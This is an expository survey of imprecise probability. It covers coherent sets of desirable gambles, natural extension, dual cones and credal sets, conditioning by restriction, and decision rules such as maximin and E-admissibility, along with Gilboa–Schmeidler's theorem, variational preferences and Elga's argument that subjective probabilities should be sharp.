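Walley interprets lower expectations as buying prices. An agent who pays α for f is left with f(x) − α at each outcome x, so agreeing to that price is the same as accepting the gamble f − α. Likewise, giving up g in exchange for f is the same as accepting f − g. We can therefore start more simply from the gambles the agent would accept, without using prices or comparisons. Accepting f means agreeing to receive f(x) once the outcome x is known, which means paying if f(x) is negative (de Cooman 2010, *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP*).

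### Axioms for desirable gambles

Call a gamble *positive* if it never pays less than 0 and pays more than 0 at some outcome. A gamble is *desirable* for an agent if she strictly prefers it to doing nothing. For de Cooman and Miranda (2014), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, a set D of desirable gambles is *coherent* if it meets conditions equivalent to these four:

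- The gamble that always pays 0 is not in D.
- Every positive gamble is in D.
- If f is in D, then so is λf for every number λ > 0.
- If f and g are in D, then so is f + g.

Together they exclude every gamble f that can lose but can never gain. For such an f, the gamble −f is positive and so desirable. If f were also desirable, the sum of f and −f would be desirable, but that sum is 0, which is not desirable.

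A gamble on n outcomes is a list of n payoffs, or a point in n-dimensional space. The scaling axiom implies that D contains the ray from the origin through each of its points. D also contains every mixture wf + (1 − w)g of its members f and g, since we can scale f by w and g by 1 − w and then add. D is therefore a convex cone without the origin, which the first axiom excludes.

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates cones of acceptable gambles with a coin toss. Each gamble is a pair of payoffs, the first for heads and the second for tails. If Alice knows nothing about the coin, she accepts only positive gambles, which fill a quarter of the plane. If she also accepts (−0.1, 1) and (1, −0.1), her acceptable gambles fill a wider wedge. If she thinks the coin is fair, they fill half the plane, made up of the gambles whose two payoffs add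 up to at least 0. The wedge can't get any wider without exposing her to a sure loss. For example, if she accepted (−2, 0.5) together with (1.5, −1), which is already in the half-plane, she would lose 0.5 whichever way the coin landed.

The gambles (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie on the edge of the half-plane, but they cannot both be desirable because their sum is 0. Many authors prefer to work with *almost desirable* gambles, which become desirable when we add any constant ε > 0. These form a closed cone that includes 0 and the whole boundary, and coherence then requires only that no gamble in the cone loses at every outcome. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) lists several more variants of the axioms. With finitely many outcomes, they differ only over gambles on the boundary.

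The scaling and addition axioms are the easiest to doubt. Someone who would risk 10 cents to win a dollar might not risk 10,000 dollars to win 100,000. Measuring payoffs in utility instead of money avoids this problem only if the utilities of separate gambles can be added together. Miranda counts this assumption among the weak points of the approach.

The converse of the addition axiom fails, because an agent may refuse each of two gambles separately but accept them together. For example, the urn bettor may refuse a bet on black at 0.30 and a bet on yellow at 0.30, but accept the pair.

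### Sure loss and natural extension

Nobody can list a whole cone of gambles. As with bounds on expectations, a person names a few and natural extension supplies the rest. If A is the set of gambles she names, its natural extension consists of all the sums

$$\lambda_1f_1+\dots+\lambda_kf_k,\qquad \lambda_i>0,$$

in which each fᵢ is either in A or positive. If some such sum of gambles from A alone never pays more than 0, no coherent set contains A. Otherwise the natural extension is coherent, and it is the smallest coherent set that contains A, because any other must contain the same sums. It is also the intersection of all the coherent sets that contain A. Quaeghebeur calls it the least committal extension, since it commits the agent to nothing that her own judgements and the axioms do not imply.

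A sure loss can be harder to spot than that of someone who pays 0.60 for a bet on each of two possible outcomes. In an example of Miranda's, three gambles depend on who wins the football World Cup:

| Gamble | Brazil | France | Spain | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| f₃ | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 |

Someone who would pay up to 1 for f₁ and up to 1.8 for f₂ should be happy to buy f₁ for 0.8 and two copies of f₂ for 1.5 each. But she then loses 2.8 if Brazil wins, 5.8 if France wins, 1.8 if Spain wins and 0.2 otherwise.

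If she lowers her price for f₁ to 0, the sure loss disappears. Suppose she then offers 2 for f₃. Miranda combines f₁ and f₂ to show that this is too low and that she should be ready to pay 2.5. Her prices imply an even higher figure. Buying two copies of f₁ for 0 and two of f₂ for 1.8 each gives her −1.6, −3.6, −4.6 and 0 in the four cases. Buying f₃ for 3 gives her −0.5, −2.1, −2.6 and 0, which is at least as good in every case. She should therefore be ready to pay any price below 3, even though 3 is the most f₃ can pay, because her prices for f₁ and f₂ fit only the distribution that gives "Other" a probability of 1.

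De Cooman and Miranda compare natural extension to deduction in logic. The gambles that the agent names are like premises, scaling and adding are like rules of inference, and naming gambles that no coherent set contains is like asserting a contradiction. Some theorems of probability do follow in this way, without any mention of distributions. Benavoli and colleagues use the example of Markov's inequality. Let x be an unknown quantity that is never negative, and suppose that Alice regards m as a fair price for it, so that she accepts both x − m and m − x (in the "almost desirable" sense). Let B be a bet that pays 1 if x is at least u, where u > 0, and 0 otherwise. If she sells B for m/u, she gets

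$$\frac{m}{u}-B=\frac{1}{u}(m-x)+\Big(\frac{x}{u}-B\Big).$$

The first term on the right is a positive multiple of a gamble she accepts. The second is never negative, since x/u is at least 1 whenever B pays. So she should accept the sale, and the upper probability that x is at least u is at most m/u. For example, if the fair estimate of a waiting time is 10 minutes, the probability of waiting 40 minutes or more is at most 1/4.

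### The dual cone

A measure m values a gamble f at m(f), the sum of m(x)f(x) over all outcomes. The *dual cone* of D is

$$D^*=\{m : m(f)\ge 0\ \text{for every } f\in D\}.$$

The dual cone is a convex cone because the inequality still holds when we add two such measures or multiply one by a non-negative number. For each outcome x, D contains the gamble that pays 1 at x and nothing elsewhere, so every m in the dual cone has m(x) ≥ 0, and we need not assume separately that m is non-negative.

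Take the judgement that a is at least as probable as b, with c as the third outcome. The agent accepts the gamble (1, −1, 0), again in the "almost desirable" sense, and every gamble that never loses. A measure in the dual cone has to satisfy

$$m(a)\ge m(b),\qquad m(b)\ge0,\qquad m(c)\ge0.$$

We can write any such measure as

$$m=\big(m(a)-m(b)\big)(1,0,0)+m(b)(1,1,0)+m(c)(0,0,1),$$

and none of the three coefficients is negative. The measures (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore generate the dual cone. Their masses are 1, 2 and 1, and dividing by these gives (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the vertices of the credal set that the previous section found for this judgement.

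We can also go back from measures to gambles. A gamble f has a non-negative value under all three generators if f(a) ≥ 0, f(a) + f(b) ≥ 0 and f(c) ≥ 0. Every such gamble is a sum of non-negative multiples of (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so we have recovered the closed cone we started with. In general, the dual of the dual of a closed convex cone is the cone itself.

*A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) proves that closed coherent cones of gambles correspond one to one with credal sets. The proof, like that of the envelope theorem, separates a convex set from a point outside it.

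1. Let K be a closed coherent cone of gambles. Some gamble lies outside K, since K contains no sure losses. A hyperplane through the origin separates this gamble from K, and its coefficients form a measure in the dual cone that is not 0.
2. This measure is non-negative, so its mass is positive, and dividing by the mass gives a distribution. The members of the dual cone with mass 1 therefore form a non-empty set. The set is closed and convex because it is where the closed convex dual cone meets the simplex, so it is a credal set.
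3. Conversely, let C be any credal set, and take all the measures λp with λ ≥ 0 and p in C. The sum of λp and μq is λ + μ times a mixture of p and q, so these measures form a convex cone. The cone is closed because C is closed, bounded and does not contain 0.
4. Every non-zero measure in this cone has exactly one multiple with mass 1, so its members of mass 1 are exactly those of C. Taking the dual gives the corresponding cone of gambles.

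| State of belief | Gambles in the closed cone | Generators of the dual cone | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance about a, b and c | f(a), f(b), f(c) ≥ 0 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | The whole simplex |
| a at least as probable as b | f(a), f(c), f(a) + f(b) ≥ 0 | (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | A triangle |
| The urn | f(red) + 2f(black) ≥ 0 and f(red) + 2f(yellow) ≥ 0 | (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) | A line segment |
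| A single distribution p | p(f) ≥ 0 | p | One point |

An agent who accepts more gambles has fewer measures in her dual cone. We can find the lower expectation of f in two ways. One is to find the highest α for which f − α is at least as large, at every outcome, as some combination of accepted gambles. The other is to find the distribution in the credal set that gives f the lowest expectation. These are the two sides of the linear-programming duality we used to confirm Jack's price for the third prize.

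The correspondence depends on the axiom that the agent accepts every positive gamble. *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics* (2019) shows that closed cones which break the coherence axioms have signed measures on the dual side. Suppose, for instance, that there are two outcomes and somebody accepts free bets on the first and sure gains, but refuses a free bet on the second. Her dual cone contains the signed measure (2, −1), which values the bet she refuses at −1. Such refusals need not be perverse. It can be very hard to check that a complicated gamble never loses, and Benavoli and colleagues study agents who accept only those for which they can check this efficiently. In a similar spirit, *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (2009) states the natural extension theorem for any convex cone of automatically accepted gambles. (Signed measures appear in infra-Bayesianism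 too, where a constant makes up for the negative mass.)

### Restriction in place of conditioning

Cones of measures are convenient when the agent learns whether an event B occurs. The *called-off* version of a gamble f pays f(x) if x is in B and 0 otherwise. Under De Cooman and Miranda's rule for updating a set of desirable gambles, a gamble on the outcomes in B is desirable after the agent learns that B occurs if its called-off version is desirable now.

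The value of the called-off gamble under a measure m is the sum of m(x)f(x) over the outcomes in B. We get the same number if we keep f unchanged and set m to 0 outside B, so calling off gambles corresponds to restricting measures to B. Bayes' rule also divides by the remaining mass, but with measures we can put off this division until we want a probability.

Suppose the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow. The two generators for the urn, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), become (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Dividing by their masses, 3 and 1, shows that the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1. Restriction is linear, so we only need to restrict the generators. A second observation removes more mass, and we don't need to divide between the two observations.

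Prices lead to the same answer. If the bettor pays μ for a bet on red that is called off if the ball is yellow, her payoffs are 1 − μ on red, −μ on black and 0 on yellow. For μ between 0 and 1, the worst case is the urn with no yellow balls, which gives an expected value of (1 − μ)/3 − 2μ/3 = 1/3 − μ. The highest price she will pay is therefore 1/3. The *Generalised Bayes Rule* extends this calculation to any f. The new lower expectation of f is the number μ for which f − μ, called off if B does not occur, has a lower expectation of 0. This number is unique if B has a positive lower probability.

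The mass left after restriction also equals the probability that each distribution gave to the observation. When the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, the all-black distribution (1/3, 2/3, 0) keeps a mass of 1, whereas the all-yellow distribution (1/3, 0, 2/3) keeps only 1/3. This information is lost in a cone, which contains every positive multiple of its members, but can be preserved in a set of measures that is not a cone.

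Called-off gambles raise a further problem when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a partition divides the outcomes into events and, for each event, the version of f called off outside that event is desirable. If there are finitely many events, f is the sum of these versions, so it is desirable too. The four axioms do not imply this for infinite partitions, and Walley argued for adding it as another axiom, called *conglomerability*. De Cooman and Miranda call the issue controversial and avoid it by keeping their outcome spaces finite.

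Restricting a measure to an event never requires dividing by 0, but it can produce the zero measure. In an example of Benavoli and colleagues, there are two outcomes, and the closed cone contains every gamble whose payoff on outcome 1 is at least 0. The only distribution that gives all these gambles nonnegative expectation is (1, 0), and restricting it to outcome 2 produces the zero measure. The agent accepts every gamble that pays 0 on outcome 1, whatever it pays on outcome 2, so if she learns that outcome 2 has occurred, she will accept any loss. A coherent set of desirable gambles in the strict sense excludes every gamble that can lose but cannot gain, so updating it always gives another coherent set.

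### What the boundary records

Different coherent sets can have the same closure, and therefore the same dual cone, credal set and lower expectations. These sets all include every gamble with a positive lower expectation and exclude every gamble with a negative one, so they can differ only over gambles whose lower expectation is 0, which lie on the boundary. The smallest of these sets consists of the positive gambles and the gambles with a positive lower expectation.

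Two people can share a credal set and still differ in their strict preferences. Suppose that Ann and Bea both have the credal set with p(a) ≥ p(b). Ann has the smallest set of desirable gambles that fits it. Bea also finds (1, −1, 0) desirable, along with everything that follows from it by natural extension. The bets on a and on b both have a lower expectation of 0, because the credal set allows c to be certain, in which case neither bet can win. Bea strictly prefers the bet on a, because the difference between the two bets is (1, −1, 0). Ann has no preference between them, but would swap the bet on b for the bet on a if offered any bonus, however small.

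The difference between Ann and Bea becomes more serious when they learn that c did not occur. Their credal set contains the distribution (0, 0, 1), so the event {a, b} has a lower probability of 0. Any gamble that is called off if c occurs has an expected value of 0 under this distribution, so its lower expectation cannot be positive. Ann is therefore left with only the positive gambles and is completely ignorant about a and b, although she initially judged a to be at least as probable as b. Bea still finds (1, −1) desirable, so for her the probability of a is between 1/2 and 1.

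Anyone who works with the credal set alone must choose a rule for such cases. Quaeghebeur assumes complete ignorance whenever the observation has lower probability 0, which gives Ann's answer. Applying Bayes' rule only to the distributions in the set that give {a, b} positive probability gives Bea's answer.

Bayes' rule cannot be applied when every distribution in the set gives the observation probability 0. De Cooman and Miranda adapt an example by Serafín Moral in which two variables can each be a or b, and the first is certain to be b. A gamble that pays 2 if both variables are a, −1 if the first is a and the second is b, and 0 otherwise has expected value 0 under every distribution in the credal set. One coherent set of gambles compatible with the credal set excludes this gamble. Another includes it, along with every other gamble that pays 0 when the first variable is b and whose other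 two payoffs have a positive sum. If the first variable turns out to be a, an agent with the smaller set is completely ignorant about the second variable, while an agent with the larger set considers a and b equally likely.

With a single distribution over finitely many outcomes, one might dismiss events of probability 0 as unimportant, but events with a *lower* probability of 0 are much more common. In the urn, both black and yellow have a lower probability of 0, and under complete ignorance so does every event that is not certain.

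The boundary can be described with sequences of distributions, though not with single distributions alone. In such a sequence, called a *lexicographic probability*, the first distribution decides whether a gamble is desirable and the later ones only break ties. Benavoli and colleagues show that coherent sets of desirable gambles correspond to suitable sets of these sequences. In Moral's example, the second distribution might give probability 1/2 to each of the two outcomes in which the first variable is a. The disputed gamble then has an expected value of 0 under the first distribution and 1/2 under the second, so the second distribution breaks the tie in the gamble's favour.

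## Choosing between options with a credal set

If option f has a higher expected value than option g under every distribution in an agent's credal set, she has a clear reason to choose f. For many pairs of options, neither has the higher expected value under every distribution, and decision theorists disagree about what she may do when she still has to act.

### Three rules and one coin

*Maximin expected utility* picks the option with the highest lower expectation. *Maximality* permits an option unless some rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. *E-admissibility*, which Levi proposed, permits an option if the set contains at least one distribution under which no rival has a higher expected value.

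Suppose the probability p of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4, and an agent can choose a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure payment of 0.55. The expected values are p, 1 − p and 0.55. Each bet's expected value can be as low as 1/4, so maximin picks the sure payment. E-admissibility permits all three options, since the bet on heads is best when p is above 0.55, the bet on tails is best when p is below 0.45, and the sure payment is best in between. Maximality also permits all three, because an option that is best for some value of p cannot be worse than the same rival for every value of p.

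Maximality and E-admissibility come apart when we change the sure payment.

| Sure payment | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Sure payment | Sure payment | Sure payment |
| 0.55 | Sure payment | All three | All three |
| 0.45 | Sure payment | Either bet | All three |
| 0.20 | Either bet | Either bet | Either bet |

A sure payment of 0.45 is never best, because one of the bets always has an expected value of at least 1/2. But neither bet beats it under every distribution, since the bet on heads is worth less than 0.45 when the probability of heads is 1/4, and the bet on tails is worth less when it is 3/4. The sure payment is therefore maximal but not E-admissible. Maximality compares options in pairs, so a different distribution can be used against each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which the option does at least as well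 as every rival.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three rules agree with expected utility when the set has a single member. Troffaes (2018) compares them with several others in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* reproduces his ordering of the rules by strictness. Any option that maximin picks is also maximal, and so is any E-admissible option. *Maximax* picks an option with the highest upper expectation, and that option is always E-admissible. *Interval dominance* is looser than maximality, since it excludes an option only if the option's upper expectation is below some rival's lower expectation. It would permit the bet on heads even when the same bet with a bonus of 0.1 is available, because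 the two ranges of expected values overlap.

The loose rules may give little guidance, because they can return anything from one option to the whole list (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024). Levi used E-admissibility as a first filter, after which agents could apply further tests that reflect their values. If a further test compares worst cases, the agent takes the sure payment when it is 0.55 but takes one of the bets when it is 0.45.

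Maximin's choice at 0.45 looks odd, since the agent knows that one of the bets is worth more than that, though not which one. If she can toss a fair coin to decide between the bets, her expected value is 1/2 whatever p is, so all three rules reject the sure 0.45. The minimax theorem of game theory generalises this. Suppose the agent can choose any random mixture of finitely many options. If an option is not best under any distribution in her credal set, some mixture beats it under all of them. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same options, and maximin always picks one that is best under some distribution in the set.

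*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats maximin choice as a zero-sum game in which an adversary picks the distribution. In this game, tossing a coin to choose between options helps only if the adversary has to pick the distribution before seeing how the coin lands.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

So far maximin is just one rule among several. In a working paper that a journal published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived it from conditions on preferences. They do not assume a credal set. They start with an agent who ranks *acts*, where an act assigns to each outcome in X a lottery over prizes. The lotteries have known probabilities, but nothing is said about the probabilities of the outcomes in X. To mix two acts in given proportions, one mixes their lotteries at each outcome. A *constant* act gives the same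 lottery at every outcome. The axioms are:

- *Weak order*: the agent can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- *Certainty-independence*: she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers a mixture of f with a constant act h to the same mixture of g with h.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's at every outcome, then f is at least as good as g.
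- *Uncertainty aversion*: if she is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- *Non-degeneracy*: she is not indifferent between all acts.

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u for lotteries and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of distributions such that

$$f\succsim g\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\min_{p\in C}p(u(f))\ \ge\ \min_{p\in C}p(u(g)).$$

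The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and u(f) is the gamble whose payoffs are the utilities of f's lotteries. The function u is unique up to the choice of its zero and unit, and non-degeneracy makes C unique.

The usual independence axiom is like certainty-independence, except that h can be any act rather than only a constant one. It would require a preference for red over black in Ellsberg's urn to survive when we mix both bets with a bet on yellow, and the common choices violate this requirement. They don't violate certainty-independence, which doesn't apply because a bet on yellow is not constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the usual axiom ignores hedging. A constant act cannot hedge anything, so mixing it in should not change the ranking.

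Uncertainty aversion covers the cases in which mixing does hedge. Gilboa and Schmeidler open with two urns that each hold 100 red or black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown proportion. People are often indifferent between betting on red and on black from the second urn, but prefer either bet on the first. An even mixture of the two bets on the second urn wins with probability 1/2 whichever ball is drawn, so it has the same chance of winning as a bet on the first. These people therefore strictly prefer the mixture to either bet on the second urn alone, as uncertainty aversion allows.

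The proof turns the axioms into the four properties in the envelope theorem.

1. For constant acts, certainty-independence is the usual independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility supplies u.
2. By continuity and monotonicity, every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let I(f) be the utility of that constant act, where f now stands for the act's payoffs in utility. Monotonicity makes I monotone.
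3. Mix f, and the constant act that is as good as f, with a constant act of utility 0, giving weight a to f in one case and to its equivalent in the other. Certainty-independence says that the mixtures are equally good, so I(af) = aI(f). Using a constant act of some other utility in the same way gives I(f + c) = I(f) + c.
4. If I(f) = I(g), uncertainty aversion makes the even mixture at least as good as f, so I(½f + ½g) ≥ ½I(f) + ½I(g). If I(f) and I(g) differ, add a constant to the lower one to make them equal, apply the inequality, and take the constant away again. Doubling both sides gives I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g).
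5. So I is monotone, superadditive, positively homogeneous and additive in constants. By the envelope theorem, it is the lower expectation for exactly one credal set.

If the agent were always indifferent between a mixture of equally good options and the options themselves, step 4 would give an equation, and C would contain a single distribution. If she always disliked mixing, we would get a maximum over a set instead of a minimum.

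*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls axioms of this kind natural. The most doubtful one here may be weak order, which requires the agent to rank every pair of acts. One reason for using sets of distributions was that people sometimes cannot rank two options. The theorem doesn't describe such people, but maximality and E-admissibility allow two options to be left unranked.

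### What the set stands for

The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if she ranked options by their minimum expected utility over C. Caution can affect her choices as much as opinion does, so the theorem does not support reading C as the set of distributions that her evidence leaves open, or as the set she takes seriously.

To see how, take an agent who knows only that p is between 1/4 and 3/4 and who is less cautious than maximin requires. She values a gamble at 3/4 of its lower expectation plus 1/4 of its upper expectation, an example of the *Hurwicz* rule. A gamble that pays h on heads and t on tails has an expected value of (h + t)/2 + (p − 1/2)(h − t), so she values it at

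$$\frac{h+t}{2}-\frac{|h-t|}{8}.$$

This is also its lower expectation when p ranges from 3/8 to 5/8. She therefore makes the same choices as a maximin agent with that narrower range, although she rules out no value between 1/4 and 3/4. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair could also make the same choices, if she dislikes uneven payoffs and subtracts |h − t|/8 from every expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler mention that C can be read either as a set of priors that replaces the Bayesian's single prior or as the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On the second reading, the axioms support the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. A statistician in this situation is given the set in advance, so she has to assume that her preferences reveal the same set.

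### Variational preferences

Certainty-independence implies that doubling every payoff doubles the value of a gamble. This is doubtful for people who accept a bet at small stakes but refuse it at large ones. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise a wider class of preferences, which rank gambles by

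$$V(f)=\min_{p}\big(p(f)+c(p)\big),$$

where p now ranges over all distributions on X. The penalty c(p) is convex and never negative, and its smallest value is 0. A distribution with a low penalty is one that the agent takes seriously, while a distribution with a high penalty affects the minimum only if it makes the gamble look very bad. If c is 0 on a credal set and infinite outside it, V is the lower expectation for that set, so maximin is a special case.

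The certainty-independence axiom can be weakened while the other conditions are kept. The weaker axiom requires only that, if the agent prefers a mixture of f with some constant act to the same mixture of g with that act, she still does when another constant act replaces it and the mixing weight stays the same. The functional that represents her preferences is then still additive in constants, but it need not be positively homogeneous, and it is concave but not necessarily superadditive.

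With our coin, let c(p) = (p − 1/2)² for p between 0 and 1. A bet that pays s on heads, for s up to 1, has its minimum at p = 1/2 − s/2, and

$$V=\frac{s}{2}-\frac{s^2}{4}.$$

A bet that pays 1 is worth 0.25 to the agent, but one that pays 0.1 is worth 0.0475, close to the 0.05 it would be worth if the coin were known to be fair. She therefore prefers a sure 0.4 to the larger bet. If we scale both options down to a tenth, she prefers the bet, because 0.0475 is more than the sure 0.04. Scaling down is the same as mixing with a constant act of utility 0, so her preferences violate certainty-independence.

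The class includes the *multiplier preferences* that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, which are widely used in macroeconomics and finance. An agent with such preferences has a reference distribution q, which she doesn't fully trust. Her penalty is θ times the relative entropy of p from q, a standard measure of how far p departs from q. The minimum has a closed form,

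$$V(f)=-\theta\log q\big(e^{-f/\theta}\big).$$

For a bet that pays 1 on heads, this value is about 0.38 when q is a fair coin and θ = 1. It approaches 1/2 as θ grows and 0 as θ shrinks, so θ measures the agent's trust in q. Strzalecki gives axioms that single out multiplier preferences and shows how to measure such a parameter from choices.

The constants that infra-Bayesianism attaches to measures enter the minimum in the same way as c(p).

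### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Suppose the sure payment is 0.26. An agent who follows maximin takes it over the bet on heads, because 0.26 is more than 1/4, the bet's lowest expected value. Yet the bet has a higher expected value for every p above 0.26, which is nearly the whole range. The agent seems to base her choice on one extreme distribution and ignore the rest of her set.

Part of the complaint is mistaken. Maximin considers the worst distribution in the set, which is usually much milder than the worst outcome. The agent takes the bet on heads over a sure 0.24, even though the bet may pay nothing. She evaluates bets on heads at p = 1/4 and bets on tails at p = 3/4, so she does not believe in a single pessimistic distribution. The rule becomes more cautious as the set widens.

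The phrase "nearly the whole range" also assumes we can measure how much of the set lies on each side of 0.26. A credal set doesn't include such a measure, and the answer depends on whether we describe the coin by the probability of heads or by the odds, as with the principle of indifference. An agent who has weights for the distributions can average over them, which makes her a Bayesian with a second-order distribution. If she only thinks that the extremes deserve less attention, she can use a penalty c(p).

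These replies defend maximin when the agent chose her set with the rule in mind. They are weaker when the set only records which distributions her evidence leaves open. That set may include distributions that nobody would want to act on, and if she removes them to avoid excessive caution, the set no longer represents only her evidence.

Wide sets cause another problem. Suppose someone offers the urn bettor a free ticket that pays 1 if the ball is black. Its lower expectation is 0, the same as having no ticket, so maximin lets her turn down a free ticket that might pay out. Chandler notes that maximality, E-admissibility and the other rules above have the same defect. A separate principle can forbid such choices, but he finds adding one somewhat ad hoc and doubts that the principle is sound. Someone who starts from sets of desirable gambles doesn't need to add one, because the ticket is a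 positive gamble and the axioms already require every positive gamble to be desirable.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable rule for how agents with sets of probabilities should choose. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows about both bets in advance and decides on A, then immediately on B. She cares only about money, in proportion to the amount, and her opinion of H does not change. Accepting both bets gains 5 dollars for certain, while refusing both gains nothing.

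If p is the probability of H, then A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and B has 25p − 10. Anyone with a single probability accepts at least one of them, since A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and B is favourable when p is above 0.4. Now suppose that the agent's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8. If we list the four possible courses of action, we get:

| Course | Expected value | Lowest | Highest | Best when |
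|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.6 |
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | −5 | 12.5 | p ≤ 0.4 |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | −7.5 | 10 | p ≥ 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

If the agent could choose one of these courses at the start, no rule in this section would let her refuse both bets. But she faces the bets one at a time. Judged separately, each is favourable under some of her distributions and unfavourable under others, so E-admissibility and maximality let her refuse A and then refuse B. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. He admits he has no further argument for it and can only ask the reader to imagine such an agent vividly.

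He then looks for a rule that would avoid the result. An agent could bet according to the midpoint of her interval, here 45 per cent, but then she should value a 100-dollar ticket on H at exactly 45 dollars. If the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. (The midpoint rule turned out to be worse than Elga first thought, since it need not match any single distribution. For the credal set in which a is at least as probable as b, the midpoints for a, b and c are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 5/4.)

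Other proposals link the two decisions. On one, refusing A should narrow the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, after which she would accept B. But she would then change her opinion of H without learning anything about it. On others, she should plan to accept B when she refuses A, or the pair of refusals is irrational even though each refusal is acceptable. Elga replies by comparing two versions of a woman called Sally, one who has refused A and one who was never offered it. Both care only about money, they have the same opinion of H, and accepting B has the same monetary consequences for each. He concludes that rationality cannot require one of them to accept B and allow the other to refuse.

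Maximin avoids these problems if the agent looks ahead. If she has accepted A, she would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee her 5 dollars, while A alone has a worst-case expectation of −5. If she has refused A, she would refuse B too, because B alone has a worst-case expectation of −7.5. Accepting A therefore leads to a sure 5 dollars and refusing it leads to 0, so she accepts A and then B. Maximin is also consistent with Elga's point about the two versions of Sally, since both would refuse B. Only an agent who already holds A has a reason to accept B, as a hedge.

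Chandler proves that a maximin agent will accept at least one of the bets, whatever her probability interval for H. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, she will accept B after refusing A. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a worst-case value of at most 0, whereas accepting A guarantees an expected value of at least 5 if she then chooses sensibly about B. The proof assumes that she remembers her first choice and knows in advance that her decision rule and her opinion of H will stay the same. A maximin agent who judged each bet alone would refuse both, but in Elga's set-up she knows beforehand that both will be offered. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted that maximin escapes his criticism, but added that it has other surprising consequences, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

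Under the more permissive rules, an agent who looks ahead can still refuse both bets. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to accept or refuse B whatever she does about A. E-admissibility permits her to refuse A, because refusing is better by 5 under the distribution with p = 0.8. Once she has refused A, it also permits her to refuse B, because refusing is better by 7.5 under the distribution with p = 0.1. She can justify each refusal by a distribution in her set, but no single distribution justifies both.

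Levi accepted this consequence of his theory. In his view, an agent need not use the same distribution in two different decisions. Chandler points out that refusing both bets doesn't violate the usual rule against choosing a dominated option, since the agent never faces a single choice between taking both and taking neither. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. These replies show that Elga's premise needs an argument, but they do little to make refusing both bets look sensible when the agent could foresee the sure gain.

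The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the absence of a good decision rule would not show that sets of distributions misrepresent belief, because the same difficulty arises for goods that people cannot rank. Suppose someone has no preference between two jobs, even if the first comes with a small bonus. She may give up the first job with its bonus for the second, and later give up the second for the first without the bonus. Each exchange looks permissible, but together they lose her the bonus. Few people would conclude that she must have had an exact rate of exchange between the jobs.

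## Whether a belief set should be convex

A credal set is convex by definition, but the decision rules make sense for any set of distributions, and the distributions consistent with what someone knows do not always form a convex set. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, and the agent has no idea which. Any credal set that contains both of these distributions also contains the distribution of a fair coin, even though she knows the coin is not fair.

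### The case for including mixtures

Replacing a belief set with its convex hull doesn't change the choices of an agent who follows maximin, because the two sets have the same lower expectations. It doesn't change which options are maximal either, because if f has a higher expected value than g under every distribution in the set, it also has a higher expected value under every mixture of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem requires the set C to be closed and convex only to make it unique.

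Levi's rule, E-admissibility, does depend on the difference, and he had a positive reason for including the mixtures. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) discusses Ellsberg's urn and counts the all-black distribution, the all-yellow distribution and every weighted average of the two as permissible, meaning that the agent may use any of them to calculate expected utilities.

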